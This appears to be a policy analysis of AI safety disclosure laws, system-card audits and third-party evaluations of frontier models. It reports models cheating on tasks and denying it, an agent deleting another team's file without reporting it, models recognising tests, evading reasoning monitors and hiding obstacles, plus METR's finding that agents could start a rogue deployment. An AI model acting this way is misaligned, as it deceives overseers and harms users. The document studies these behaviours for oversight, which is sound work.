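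The example assumes that the developer is free not to test, that its only reason to test is the effect on the model's value, and that the state can tell whether the developer has results. It also assumes that silence is worth 6 under both rules, which is too simple. Polinsky and Shavell point out that under a mandate, silence means a firm hasn't tested, so buyers assume an average risk. Under voluntary disclosure, silence might also mean the firm is hiding bad results, so buyers assume a higher risk.

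Correcting for this strengthens the result. Suppose testing is too expensive for half of the developers, while the other half test at a cost of 1 and publish only good results. Of the models without published results, two-thirds are then untested and worth 6 on average, and one-third are dangerous and worth 2, so buyers value such a model at about 4.7. Under voluntary disclosure, testing is worth about 6.3 after its cost, and its advantage over not testing grows from 1 to about 1.7. Polinsky and Shavell prove that, in their model, information is always worth more to the firm under voluntary disclosure than under mandatory disclosure.

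Compelling disclosure doesn't always stop testing, however. If customers would pay 13 for a model shown to be safe, testing would be worth 6.5 even with compelled disclosure, and the developer would test. Hospitals or banks that buy only well-tested models could make testing worthwhile in this way.

#### Whether less testing is a loss

Economists disagree about how much this matters. Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, concluded that voluntary disclosure leads people to spend too much on acquiring information, and that mandatory disclosure is desirable for sellers. In his model, only buyers may need to be free to stay silent. Testing is excessive in the example above because the average model is worth 6 whether or not anyone tests. Each test costs 1 and only moves money from developers with bad results to developers with good ones.

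In Polinsky and Shavell's model, testing is useful because it helps consumers avoid a dangerous product and buy more of a safe one. But a firm doesn't capture all of that benefit. With a straight-line demand curve and compelled disclosure, it captures exactly half, so it tests too little. Voluntary disclosure can partly correct this by making tests more profitable. Polinsky and Shavell find that either rule can be better for society, but they could not find a simple condition that determines which one is.

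In their model, the advantage of voluntary disclosure is that more good news comes out. For catastrophic risk, bad news is more useful to the public, which favors a mandate. But the model also assumes that firms choose their level of care before they learn the results, so a bad result can't lead to a safer product. An AI developer can add safeguards or delay a release after a bad test, even if it tells nobody. If a mandate discourages such tests, it could therefore do more harm than the model implies.

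A developer also watches a model throughout training and may suspect a formal test's result before running it. *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law* finds that when sellers know more than buyers before they investigate, mandatory disclosure no longer produces the best possible outcome and voluntary disclosure is sometimes better. A developer that expects a bad result has the strongest reason not to run the test. Polinsky and Shavell note that if firms have such suspicions, buyers will treat a decision not to test as a bad sign, which gives firms a reason to test. But buyers can do this only if they know which tests a developer skipped.

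#### What a duty to test changes

If the law also requires the test, the developer can no longer choose the untested value of 6. It tests and publishes, and the disclosure duty no longer affects whether it tests. Polinsky and Shavell say that a government able to regulate testing perfectly should also require disclosure, but they doubt that real regulators know enough to regulate testing that well. American rules require bicycle manufacturers to test brakes for a 150-pound rider but not for a heavier one. Mattress manufacturers must run a 30-minute fire resistance test but don't have to test whether the smoke is toxic. A required list of AI tests would have similar gaps, and new capabilities would probably create more each year.

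The EU's AI Act includes a duty to test, but SB 53 binds large developers only to the tests they promise in their frameworks. If SB 53 discourages testing, it should do so mainly by leading developers to write vaguer frameworks and run fewer exploratory tests beyond them. Those exploratory tests might be the most likely to find a danger nobody had anticipated.

A law could instead reward testing. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that developers could be exempt from some mandatory reporting of harms after release if they test enough beforehand and publish a summary. In the example, the exemption would have to be worth more than 1 to the developer to offset the drop from 6 to 5. Officials would lose some reports of actual harm in exchange for more tests.

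Larger penalties may not increase disclosure. Dye (2017), in *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure*, studied sellers who must pay damages to buyers if they are caught withholding an estimate of an asset's value. Sellers disclosed less often when the damages or the chance of being caught rose, probably because buyers pay more for an asset when they expect compensation, which makes withholding the estimate more profitable. This result probably doesn't apply to SB 53, since customers can't count on its fines as compensation.

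### When competitors read the warnings

Most of these models assume that readers are customers. Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, modeled a frontier AI company whose competitor also reads its warnings. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. The announcement helped defenders, but other developers also learned from it how capable the model was. Ding notes that one can't tell from public records whether the announcement changed OpenAI's plans.

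In Ding's numerical example, 20% of projects produce verified evidence of a dangerous capability, and 70% of the companies behind those projects have an advanced lead. A public warning lets defenders cut the probability of an accident by 3 percentage points, but if a rival speeds up its research, the probability rises by 4 points. The rival speeds up only if it thinks there is at least a 60% chance that the company is ahead. Advanced companies have more to lose if the rival speeds up, so they keep quiet more often. With a moderate reward for reporting, 18% of the advanced companies that find a danger issue a warning, compared with 28% of the others.

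The first three rows below come from Ding's calculations. The last two apply the same numbers to a law that requires every company to report the evidence it has.

| Arrangement | Dangerous findings reported | Chance that the rival speeds up after a public warning | Change in accident probability, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary and public, moderate reward | 21% | 61% | −0.02 |
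| Voluntary and public, large reward | 38% | 100% | +0.08 |
| Voluntary, public or confidential, moderate reward | 32% | 8% | −0.16 |
| Compelled and public | 100% | 100% | +0.20 |
| Compelled and confidential | 100% | No public warning | −0.40 |

The public mandate gets every finding reported but still makes an accident more likely. Once all companies must report, the rival knows that a reporting company has a 70% chance of being ahead, so it always speeds up. The confidential mandate avoids this, even though the example assumes a confidential report reaches fewer defenders and cuts accident risk by only 2 points.

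Ding chose these numbers for illustration, and the ranking depends on them. If a rival's acceleration added 2 points of risk instead of 4, the public mandate would reduce the probability of an accident by 0.2 points. The model also leaves out direct information about capabilities, which makes up much of what system cards contain. After a release, competitors can test the product themselves, so they have less to learn from a warning. Ding's concern therefore applies most strongly to unreleased models, and SB 53 already keeps companies' reports on those models confidential. But Ding assumes that confidential reports reach people who can act on them. California's reports go to a state emergency office, which would have to pass on the warning before a software company could fix anything.

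### Who penalizes a risky developer

The case against mandates and the worry about testing both depend on a developer losing something when outsiders think its model is dangerous. That is plausible for risks to customers. A bank, for example, would presumably pay to avoid an AI agent that sends money to the wrong accounts. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), businesses that build products on an AI model bear some of the costs when it behaves unsafely, so they pay more for a safer one, and competition among them generally leads the developer to invest more in safety.

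The catastrophes that SB 53 covers would fall largely on people who never bought the AI model. A customer may not pay more for one that is less likely to help a stranger make a weapon. Strict liability, under which a company pays for any harm its product causes, would shift some of the cost back to the developer. In Polinsky and Shavell's economic model, strict liability makes the choice between voluntary and mandatory disclosure irrelevant, since buyers expect full compensation and don't need to know the risk. But a company can't pay for damage greater than its assets and insurance, and no payment can compensate people who are killed.

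If customers don't react to catastrophic risk, even Developer 1 has no commercial reason to publish its score when publishing costs anything. A mandate would then add all five disclosures. It would also be less likely to discourage testing, because a bad result wouldn't hurt sales. But Developer 5 wouldn't lose customers by publishing its score, so it would have no commercial reason to improve, and any pressure would have to come from officials, investors, employees or the public.

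## Audits of published documents: what system cards contain and omit

The economic models predict that developers will publish flattering results and withhold awkward ones when readers can't tell that anything is missing. Several research groups have looked for something like this by scoring developers' published documents against a checklist. Such an audit can show that a system card lacks a human comparison or that a safety framework lacks a threshold, but not whether the published figures are true or whether a company follows its own framework. A developer could therefore score well with a detailed but dishonest card, or score zero after careful testing because it published nothing.

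### More about capability than about risk

The broadest of these audits is the Foundation Model Transparency Index. For its 2025 edition, Wan and colleagues scored 13 companies' disclosures on 100 yes-or-no indicators, using each company's flagship model as of May 2025. Two researchers scored each company independently and agreed on 89% of the judgments. Seven companies wrote their own reports for the index, and Wan and colleagues compiled the other six, including those for Anthropic and xAI.

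Twelve of the 13 companies published tests of what their model could do. Only four (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) tested for risks before release and published the results at release. Five named the outside parties they had hired to evaluate risks, and three published evidence on how well their safeguards worked. Only IBM released the code and prompts that outsiders would need to repeat a risk test. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions, and such overlap can inflate a model's scores.

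Wan and colleagues suggest that the imbalance exists because good capability scores help sell a model, while risk scores could invite lawsuits. This explanation fits the theory, but the index doesn't show whether a company hid bad results or never ran the tests.

The total scores are less useful here because they give a company's water consumption the same weight as its risk tests. Anthropic and OpenAI scored 0% on computing power but 60% on risks and 80% on safeguards. The 2024 and 2025 totals are also hard to compare, because only nine of the 100 indicators stayed the same and 55 were new. Companies' willingness to take part is a clearer sign of decline. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 74% of the companies the researchers contacted in 2024 agreed to submit a report, compared with 30% in 2025.

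The index also affects the disclosures it measures. The researchers sent each company its first scores, and the companies replied with corrections, clarifications and new disclosures that raised the average score by almost 10 points. Some of that gain came from correcting the scorers' oversights. Still, a reader looking for the same information without this correspondence would probably have found less than the published scores imply.

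In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) applied a similar method to the 2023 commitments. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for public evidence, up to the end of 2024, that each of 16 signatories had met them. The average score was 53%. OpenAI met the most indicators, 25, but missed those for reporting its model's limitations and suitable uses. Apple met four. Every company reported its models' capabilities, but 11 of the 16 scored zero on the security of model weights.

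A zero in this audit means only that the researchers found no public evidence. Apart from one commitment on public reporting, the companies hadn't promised to publish any proof, and they have good reasons to keep some security measures secret. Half the signatories received passing scores for watermarking audio and images because they made no models that produce either. The two scorers initially agreed on only 76% of judgments, partly because the commitments were vague. Nobody had scored the companies before they signed, so the results can't show whether the promises changed anything.

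Companies seem to have chosen to leave some security information out of their published documents. In the 2025 index, eight of 13 companies described measures against the theft of model weights, and Wan and colleagues attribute the improvement over the earlier audit to disclosures that companies made for the index. The comparison is rough because the two samples differ. But if some companies disclose this kind of information when academics ask, a legal duty to describe security measures should get at least as much from the companies that ignored the request.

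### Frameworks that leave companies free to decide later

Safety frameworks score even lower, though on a stricter scale. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%, with a median of 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median.

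Most companies scored close to zero on commitments to look for dangers outside standard categories such as weapons and cyberattacks. All scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. Frameworks used words like "severe" or "acceptable" without tying them to measurable conditions. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" for their biggest decisions, including whether to pause development. Several measured risk relative to competitors' models, which could let standards fall across the industry at once. Seven of the 12 companies made no commitment on internal audit.

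SB 53's penalty for breaking a framework has little force when the framework is worded this vaguely. All 12 frameworks were in use before the law took effect, so the law can't be the only cause of their vagueness. Stelling and colleagues also found that some companies had weakened earlier commitments without a clear explanation. The law should help with this because it requires companies to justify every material change.

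The study's ranking and its list of common gaps are probably more reliable than its percentages, such as the 34% for Anthropic's framework. Siméon Campos, who co-wrote the study, also led the work on the risk management standard behind its criteria. That standard draws on industries with decades of practice, so a young industry will score badly against it. The scoring also records whether a commitment exists, not whether it is any good.

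### What a reader needs to judge a test result

In April 2025, OpenAI reported that its model o3 had scored 59% on a test of practical virology, the same as an earlier model, o1. The test asks a model to find what went wrong in a laboratory procedure, and OpenAI used a version in which the model picks a single correct answer. SecureBio, which wrote the test, later ran both models on a harder version, in which a model must identify every correct answer. On that version o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. A reader of OpenAI's card would have seen no progress where there had been a good deal. (OpenAI stated which version it had used, and SecureBio only published its recommendation for the harder one afterwards.)

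In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) scored three system cards from spring 2025 against STREAM, a reporting standard for chemical and biological benchmarks (fixed sets of test questions). McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) developed the standard in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, in consultation with 23 experts from government, companies and elsewhere. STREAM covers how well a card reports a test, not whether the test was good.

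The best-reported test in OpenAI's card for o3 met, at least in part, 11 of the 20 applicable criteria in the STREAM reporting standard. The best-reported test in Anthropic's card for Claude 4 met 11 of 23, and the one in Google's card for Gemini 2.5 Pro met 5 of 19. Seven criteria went unmet in all three cards. Reed and two colleagues, who had all helped write STREAM, had two analysts score most tests separately and invited the companies to object. The cards came out before the standard, but the researchers chose them for being among the most detailed of their time, so a typical card would probably have done worse.

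Four kinds of missing information matter most.

#### How hard the testers pushed the model

A low score on a dangerous task is reassuring only if the testers tried to get a high one. They can improve a model's score with better prompts, extra tools, more attempts or a version that doesn't refuse. None of the three cards fully described what the testers had done.

How testers count refusals can greatly change a model's score. Suppose a model refuses 60 of 100 biology questions and answers 32 of the other 40 correctly. It scores 32% if refusals count as wrong answers and 80% if testers leave them out. The lower score describes what an ordinary user would get, while the higher one is closer to what someone could get after defeating the safeguards, although the refused questions may have been harder. SecureBio found that Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.4 refused between 35% and 90% of the questions on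 two of its biology tests but outscored a newer model on the questions they answered. McCaslin and colleagues warn that a developer could make a model look safer by publishing only results obtained with its safeguards switched on.

A card can also overstate a model's safeguards if it reports only how often the model refuses blunt requests. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) proposes that developers report separate results for direct requests, rephrased requests, role-play, gradual escalation over several messages, and deliberate attempts to break the safeguards. It also proposes that they state whether they repeated their safety tests after later rounds of training.

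#### How people do on the same test

Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, so readers could see that it scored somewhat better than its predecessors but not whether its scores were high. When Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores from other publications, the model outscored the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three. The virology comparison understates the experts' ability because they took the harder version of the test. Human scores also need explaining, because SecureBio's experts often answer only some of the questions.

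#### What result would count as dangerous

None of the three cards stated concretely what results would have proved the company's conclusion wrong. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that its models were close to being able to meaningfully help novices create known biological threats. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, a critique on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic usually don't explain why strong results still indicate safety.

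Setting a useful threshold is hard. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, which covers eight companies, found that the most common biological tests were public benchmarks, and that models had quickly reached top scores on all of them. Once every new model scores near the maximum on a test, no threshold on it can separate a dangerous model from a merely knowledgeable one. The company then has to rely on judgment, so readers need to see its reasoning more than its scores.

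#### Which tests the developer left out

A document audit can hardly measure selective reporting, because auditors can notice a missing test only if something else points to it, such as a promise in the framework or a result in the previous model's card. McCaslin and colleagues cite cases from capability testing in which companies tried several variants of a model to do well on particular benchmarks, or compared their models with competitors' outdated scores. They warn that the same could happen with safety tests in the future, but don't claim to have found it.

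Readers could catch some selective reporting by comparing a developer's figure with someone else's, but a second figure is rarely available. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) combined public records of about 102,000 test results for 5,816 models. Only one party had reported a result for 98% of model-benchmark pairs. Where several organizations had reported the same measure, their results differed by more than the study's 5% threshold in just over half of cases.

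Differences in set-up could explain many of those gaps, but readers often can't check. In 96.5% of cases, the record lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test, such as the wording of the prompt or the maximum length of an answer. Where a developer and an outsider both reported the same test, the outsiders' records contained about 17% of these settings and the developers' contained none. The data cover thousands of minor models and mostly ordinary capability tests, and an empty field may mean that nobody copied the setting into the database. The comparison between developers and outsiders is more informative than the overall rate because both sides' results went through the same process.

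### The bad news that developers do publish

System cards can include results that reflect badly on the model. In the November 2026 card for GPT-6.2 Astra, as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (2026), OpenAI reported that the model showed more signs of knowing when it was being tested, and that in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Both findings weaken the rest of the card. If a model can recognize a test, its good behaviour there is poorer evidence of how it will behave at work. OpenAI's launch announcement, *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), reports that in two tests the new models more often failed to mention obstacles to their work, such as a missing file. The summaries that SB 53 requires cover only catastrophic risk, so OpenAI could probably have left much of this out.

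The three cards from 2025 also had strengths that their scores don't reflect. Google, unlike the other two companies, gave margins of error for its virology results. OpenAI clearly explained how it had changed another biology test from multiple choice to open answers. Reed and colleagues found that 16 of the 23 criteria were each met, in full or in part, by at least one card, so each company could improve its reporting a good deal by copying the other two.

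### Late, thin and missing cards

Studies of card quality can score only what companies publish, so they leave out the worst cases. Reed and colleagues mention that some companies had published no report for their flagship models, and that others had included too little on chemical and biological tests to score.

Well-known developers have also published safety documentation late or not at all, leaving outsiders with little or no information about the risks of models already in use. Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025, posted a brief model card in April, and on June 27 published the fuller report that Reed and colleagues scored. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card, saying it wasn't a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 and published its model card in August.

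Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI Is on the Decline* attributes the differences between companies mainly to how much each one chooses to prioritize transparency, and much less to industry-wide incentives. If so, market pressure is unlikely to make the less transparent companies disclose more, whereas a legal deadline applies to a company whatever its priorities are. Under SB 53, a developer also can't avoid a report by declaring that a model isn't at the frontier if its training passed the computing threshold.

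### Before release

Even a complete system card published at launch comes too late for anyone worried about how the company used the model beforehand. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) covers models that do privileged work inside a company, such as AI research, generating training data, testing other models or maintaining the systems they run on. It includes models also sold to customers, because a model may have access inside the company that no customer would give it. A model with goals its developers didn't intend, or one that an attacker had tampered with, could manipulate safety research, hide flaws in code or poison the training data of its successors.

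Charnock and colleagues note that SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice both cover internal use but don't specify what companies should disclose about it. They propose a four-part list of disclosures.

The first part covers capabilities. A company would explain how its internal models relate to its public ones and where they are much stronger, for instance in cyberattacks. It would also report the share of its internal computing used to run these models, and their scores on a few benchmarks relevant to automating AI research. It would report new scores every 90 days, or sooner after a major internal update. Outsiders could then see how fast AI research inside the company was speeding up, though some of the benchmarks may soon be too easy to be informative. Competitors would also learn about unreleased models, and might accelerate their own work in response, as in Ding's model of safety warnings.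 Charnock and colleagues suggest telling regulators first and the public after a short delay, and giving rounded or relative figures for computing.

Under usage, a company would list the kinds of tasks it gives the models, how long they work without human steering, and what share of the changes to its training systems human experts review. These answers would indicate how far an accident could spread before anyone noticed. Companies already disclose some of this. Anthropic disclosed that its staff used its Mythos model widely in the later stages of the model's development, and OpenAI disclosed that its researchers used its coding agent, Codex, to monitor and debug the training of new Codex releases. More detail could reveal a company's methods or embarrass it. A general summary would protect the methods, but Charnock and colleagues concede that nothing fully removes the risk to reputation.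 This weakens any voluntary version of the scheme, because a company that had stopped reviewing its models' changes would have the strongest reason to withhold the figure.

The third part is about safeguards: which monitoring and controls the company uses, whether it has tried to get the model to evade them, and how the model scores on tests for hidden or unintended goals. This information can reassure outsiders that the controls work, but it could also show an attacker, or the model itself, how to get around them. The case for confidential reporting is strongest for this part, at least for the details.

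Finally, on governance, a company would state which internal uses it prohibits, roughly how many employees have access, what it will do if a model behaves worryingly, and how often it reviews these rules. Officials could compare the company's later conduct with the stated rules, much as they can with a safety framework. A list of prohibited uses seems safe to publish, but details of who has access might help a spy choose a target.

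These are proposals, and Charnock and colleagues did not count how many companies already disclose each item. In *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, Belfield (2025) proposes that disclosure start even earlier, before training. A company would share the expected dates, computing power and capability level, along with which groups will test the model and for how many weeks. Some of this would go only to governments. Having the plan in writing would let people check later whether the company followed it. For example, if a company promised its testers eight weeks and the system card showed that they got two, readers would know to ask why.

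### Which omissions the present laws would fill

| What audits find missing | Would the present laws fill the gap? |
|---|---|
| A card at release | Yes, for models above the computing threshold |
| Any results from risk tests | Mostly. Large developers must summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, but not of other risks |
| Whether outsiders tested the model | Yes, as a statement of how far they took part |
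| Reasons for weakening a framework | Yes |
| Measurable thresholds | Partly. A framework must cover thresholds, but the company chooses the wording |
| Testing methods, human comparisons and sample questions | No. The states require only summaries. The EU's AI Office may get more |
| Tests the developer ran but left out | Rarely. An Illinois auditor might find some from 2028 |
| Risks of internal deployment | For state officials, in summary. For the public, only the general approach in a framework |
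| Training data and effects on society | Mostly no. The EU requires a public summary of training content |

The laws add the most when a developer would otherwise publish no document. xAI and Meta published no risk results with their flagship models in the 2025 index, and a similar release today would break California law if the model was above the threshold. The required summary adds little for Anthropic and OpenAI, which already published such results. A card could also comply while omitting all seven items that Reed and colleagues did not find anywhere.

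Bommasani and colleagues listed four areas in which the public lacked information: how companies acquire data, their safety and security practices, their testing before release, and the effects of their models after release. The state laws deal mainly with the second and third, and only for catastrophic risk. Legislators could easily close some of the remaining gaps by requiring developers to include testing conditions and a human comparison with each result, or explain why they are missing. Unreported tests are harder to address because a law can require a complete list, but only someone with access to the company's records can check that it is complete.

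## Studies of outside testing: what it finds and whether companies respond

A document audit can reveal a gap in a system card, but finding a danger that the developer missed requires testing the model. Outside testers have published hundreds of reports on frontier models since 2023. The largest study of how companies responded found a documented response to only a few of the serious findings.

### What happened to 211 adverse findings

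*Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (2026), by Stephen Casper and three co-authors at Harvard's Belfer Center, reviews 449 evaluation reports and sorts their findings in stages. Government institutes, academics and evaluation organizations published the reports between March 2023 and August 2026.

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| All distinct findings about frontier models | 1,120 |
| Adverse findings | 211 |
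| Adverse findings that met the criteria for significant risk | 179 |
| Of those 179, findings without a qualifying company response | 154 |

An adverse finding had to be empirical, concern an identifiable model or developer, and describe something that could be a credible hazard under frontier developers' own safety frameworks. A general paper on how AI might help hackers would not qualify, nor would a test that a model passed. Because the hazard standard comes from the developers' frameworks, they can't easily dismiss these findings as concerns they don't share.

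The study counted a company response only if the company had publicly documented a specific mitigation, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and explicitly attributed it to the finding. The response also had to be proportionate, which is partly a matter of judgment.

The UK AI Security Institute reported a typical adverse finding in July 2026. All five frontier models it tested on cybersecurity tasks cheated, and most did not admit it when asked, according to Constantin's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (2026). If one of the developers retrained its model to cheat less and credited the institute in its next system card, that would count as a response. Retraining the model without mentioning the institute would not count, nor would thanking the institute and only promising to take cheating seriously.

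By this standard, companies responded to 25 of the 179 significant findings, or 14%. The researchers also found some documented uptake by policymakers for 40 of the 211 adverse findings, but only one case involved binding action.

### What a missing response can mean

A company may have fixed a problem without announcing it, or announced the fix without crediting anyone. It may have thought the finding was wrong, or already replaced the model. An academic may have published a result without telling the company. For a report from the end of August 2026, the company had less than three months to react before the study came out.

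The public record is therefore consistent with companies having responded to anywhere from 14% to 100% of the significant findings. The share is 14% if they did nothing about the 154 findings with no documented response, 57% if they quietly dealt with half of them, and 100% if they dealt with them all. Even the 25 documented responses may overstate the testers' influence, since a company can credit a tester for a fix it had already planned.

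The sample also includes only published reports. A tester working under a confidential contract may find a problem that the developer fixes before release, as has happened with the British and American government testers, and the public may never hear of the problem or the fix. A problem that nobody fixed could stay secret under the same contract. It is hard to say which is more common.

The Belfer Center study claims only that there is limited public evidence of developers consistently responding in ways that outsiders can attribute and verify. The evidence supports that claim well, but it does not show that companies ignored 86% of serious warnings. A company that has fixed a problem can usually say so in a sentence, but no rule requires it to, so outsiders have to guess. A duty to respond publicly would remove much of the uncertainty, even if a company responded that it disagreed with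 the finding and had done nothing.

### What testers can learn with different access

#### Using the public product

Anyone with an account can test a released model. The AI security start-up Gray Swan does this on a large scale through its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, which has 17 benchmarks and reports on 78 models. Gray Swan writes the test questions and keeps them private so that they stay out of training data, although testing a closed model still sends every question to the developer's servers.

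*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports results from a benchmark of how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, across 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%, the worst score. In one case, an agent asked to free up space in a shared cache deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

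System cards rarely allow this kind of comparison. The tracker also covers companies that would never have invited a tester. But its test questions are secret, so nobody else can repeat the tests, and readers have to trust Gray Swan's work much as they have to trust a developer's.

Gray Swan also measures how well models' safeguards block attempts to get help with chemical or biological weapons. A single attempt got past the chemical safeguards 1.4% of the time for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% of the time for Gemini 4 Neon. If each attempt were independent, someone who tried 50 times would have about a 51% chance of succeeding at least once with GPT-6.2 Astra and about a 95% chance with Gemini 4 Neon. Real attempts aren't independent, and a company might close the account well before the fiftieth, but because people can try repeatedly, a low failure rate per attempt is still less reassuring than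 it looks.

A tester with access only to the public product sees the model and its filters together. If the product won't answer a question about nerve agents, the tester can't tell whether the model lacks the information, was trained to refuse, or gave an answer that separate software blocked. The difference matters if someone steals the weights and runs the model without the filters.

#### Testing internal models

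Outside testers can study an unreleased model only if the company invites them. In February and March 2026, METR ran a pilot assessment with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and their unedited written reasoning, along with information about how staff used and monitored AI agents.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examined whether these agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. METR concluded that they plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but could not have made it highly robust against attempts to shut it down. Nobody could have reached this by testing public products, because the conclusion depends on the company's monitoring as well as the model's abilities.

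Reading a model's reasoning may be less informative than it used to be. *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (Krywko, 2026) describes an experiment in which Transluce, a nonprofit lab, gave models the same tasks while changing who the user appeared to be. The effects were small on average, but models gave more cautious answers to people who seemed to work at AI labs. Older models sometimes revealed in their reasoning that they had recognized the person. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, says newer models' reasoning no longer shows this. An outside tester with full access to the reasoning could therefore miss that a model was behaving differently because of the test.

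#### Reading internal documents

Access to documents lets a reviewer check whether a company's evidence supports its conclusions. Anthropic argued in a February 2026 risk report that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR (2026) agreed with that conclusion but found the report's evidence inadequate. Part of the argument relied on a survey of how staff used the model, and METR criticized the survey's small sample and coarse questions. It also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as negative.

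METR published its original review alongside an updated one, which covered changes it expected Anthropic to make to the public report. The Belfer Center study would not count this kind of company response, because correcting a report is not a mitigation. Document access also had limits. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Anthropic's report relied substantially on non-public evidence, including internal tests of AI research ability, and that METR did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave this evidence out.

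### METR inside Anthropic

The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use to find out how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. This matters for safety because faster progress leaves less time to find and fix problems.

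METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a factor near 1.3 or 3. Its main public evidence was an index combining many benchmarks, on which Anthropic's progress had sped up by a factor of 1.9. Other reasonable analyses gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9. Bot Mutiny also reports METR's guess that about 80% of the current acceleration was due to AI.

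Internal data affected this estimate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that including Anthropic's unreleased models rules out the argument that there was one jump and otherwise no change in pace, which someone could make from the public models alone.

#### What the risk report had left out

METR also compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. The public version said that AI was making the company's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2." *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, whose central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that the overall acceleration had plausibly exceeded a factor of two. From figures in the private report, METR calculated that one leading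 indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models the company had in mid-July was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

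The public sentence matched Anthropic's central estimate, and showing that it broke SB 53's ban on false or misleading statements would probably be hard, since the ban exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. An audit of the public document couldn't have shown how close the estimate was to two, because seeing that required both versions.

#### What METR could not publish

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. METR reports that it could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could help other developers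 move faster.

The reason is serious, because if the danger is that AI research is speeding up, publishing a detailed account of how one company sped up its research could make the danger worse, much as in Ding's model of safety warnings. It is also convenient for a company that wants to protect its commercial lead, and outsiders can't tell how much each motive contributed.

Readers know more about these gaps than they would with an ordinary system card, because METR published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. But METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were quite uncertain about how to put it together. Other experts might have read the same evidence differently, and the public has only part of the material needed to question METR's judgment.

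### The proposal for full audits

In *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026), Brundage and colleagues argue that most current assessments rely on public information and public products, which rarely reveal the exact conditions of a test, whether its results generalize, or whether someone softened or withheld a negative finding. The paper outlines a more demanding system, with four "AI Assurance Levels" that describe how much confidence an audit can justify.

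- Level 1 is the best of current practice. The auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can speak mainly about a particular system. The paper recommends this level for frontier AI generally.
- Level 2 requires more non-public information, less reliance on the company's word, and a broader look at risks across the company. This is the near-term goal for the leading developers.
- Level 3 would take still less for granted and cover more of the company's systems and processes. Auditors lack the technical and organizational means to do this yet.
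- Level 4 would let the auditor rule out any significant deception by the company. This isn't yet feasible either.

METR's autumn work at Anthropic, which came after the paper, drew on interviews and internal data and looks closer to Level 2 than to Level 1. But it dealt with only one kind of risk, while a full audit would also cover misuse, information security and social harms such as addiction to AI. Brundage and colleagues warn that even a good audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks as a model changes, so they want audits to state the conditions under which their findings hold and to expire when those conditions change.

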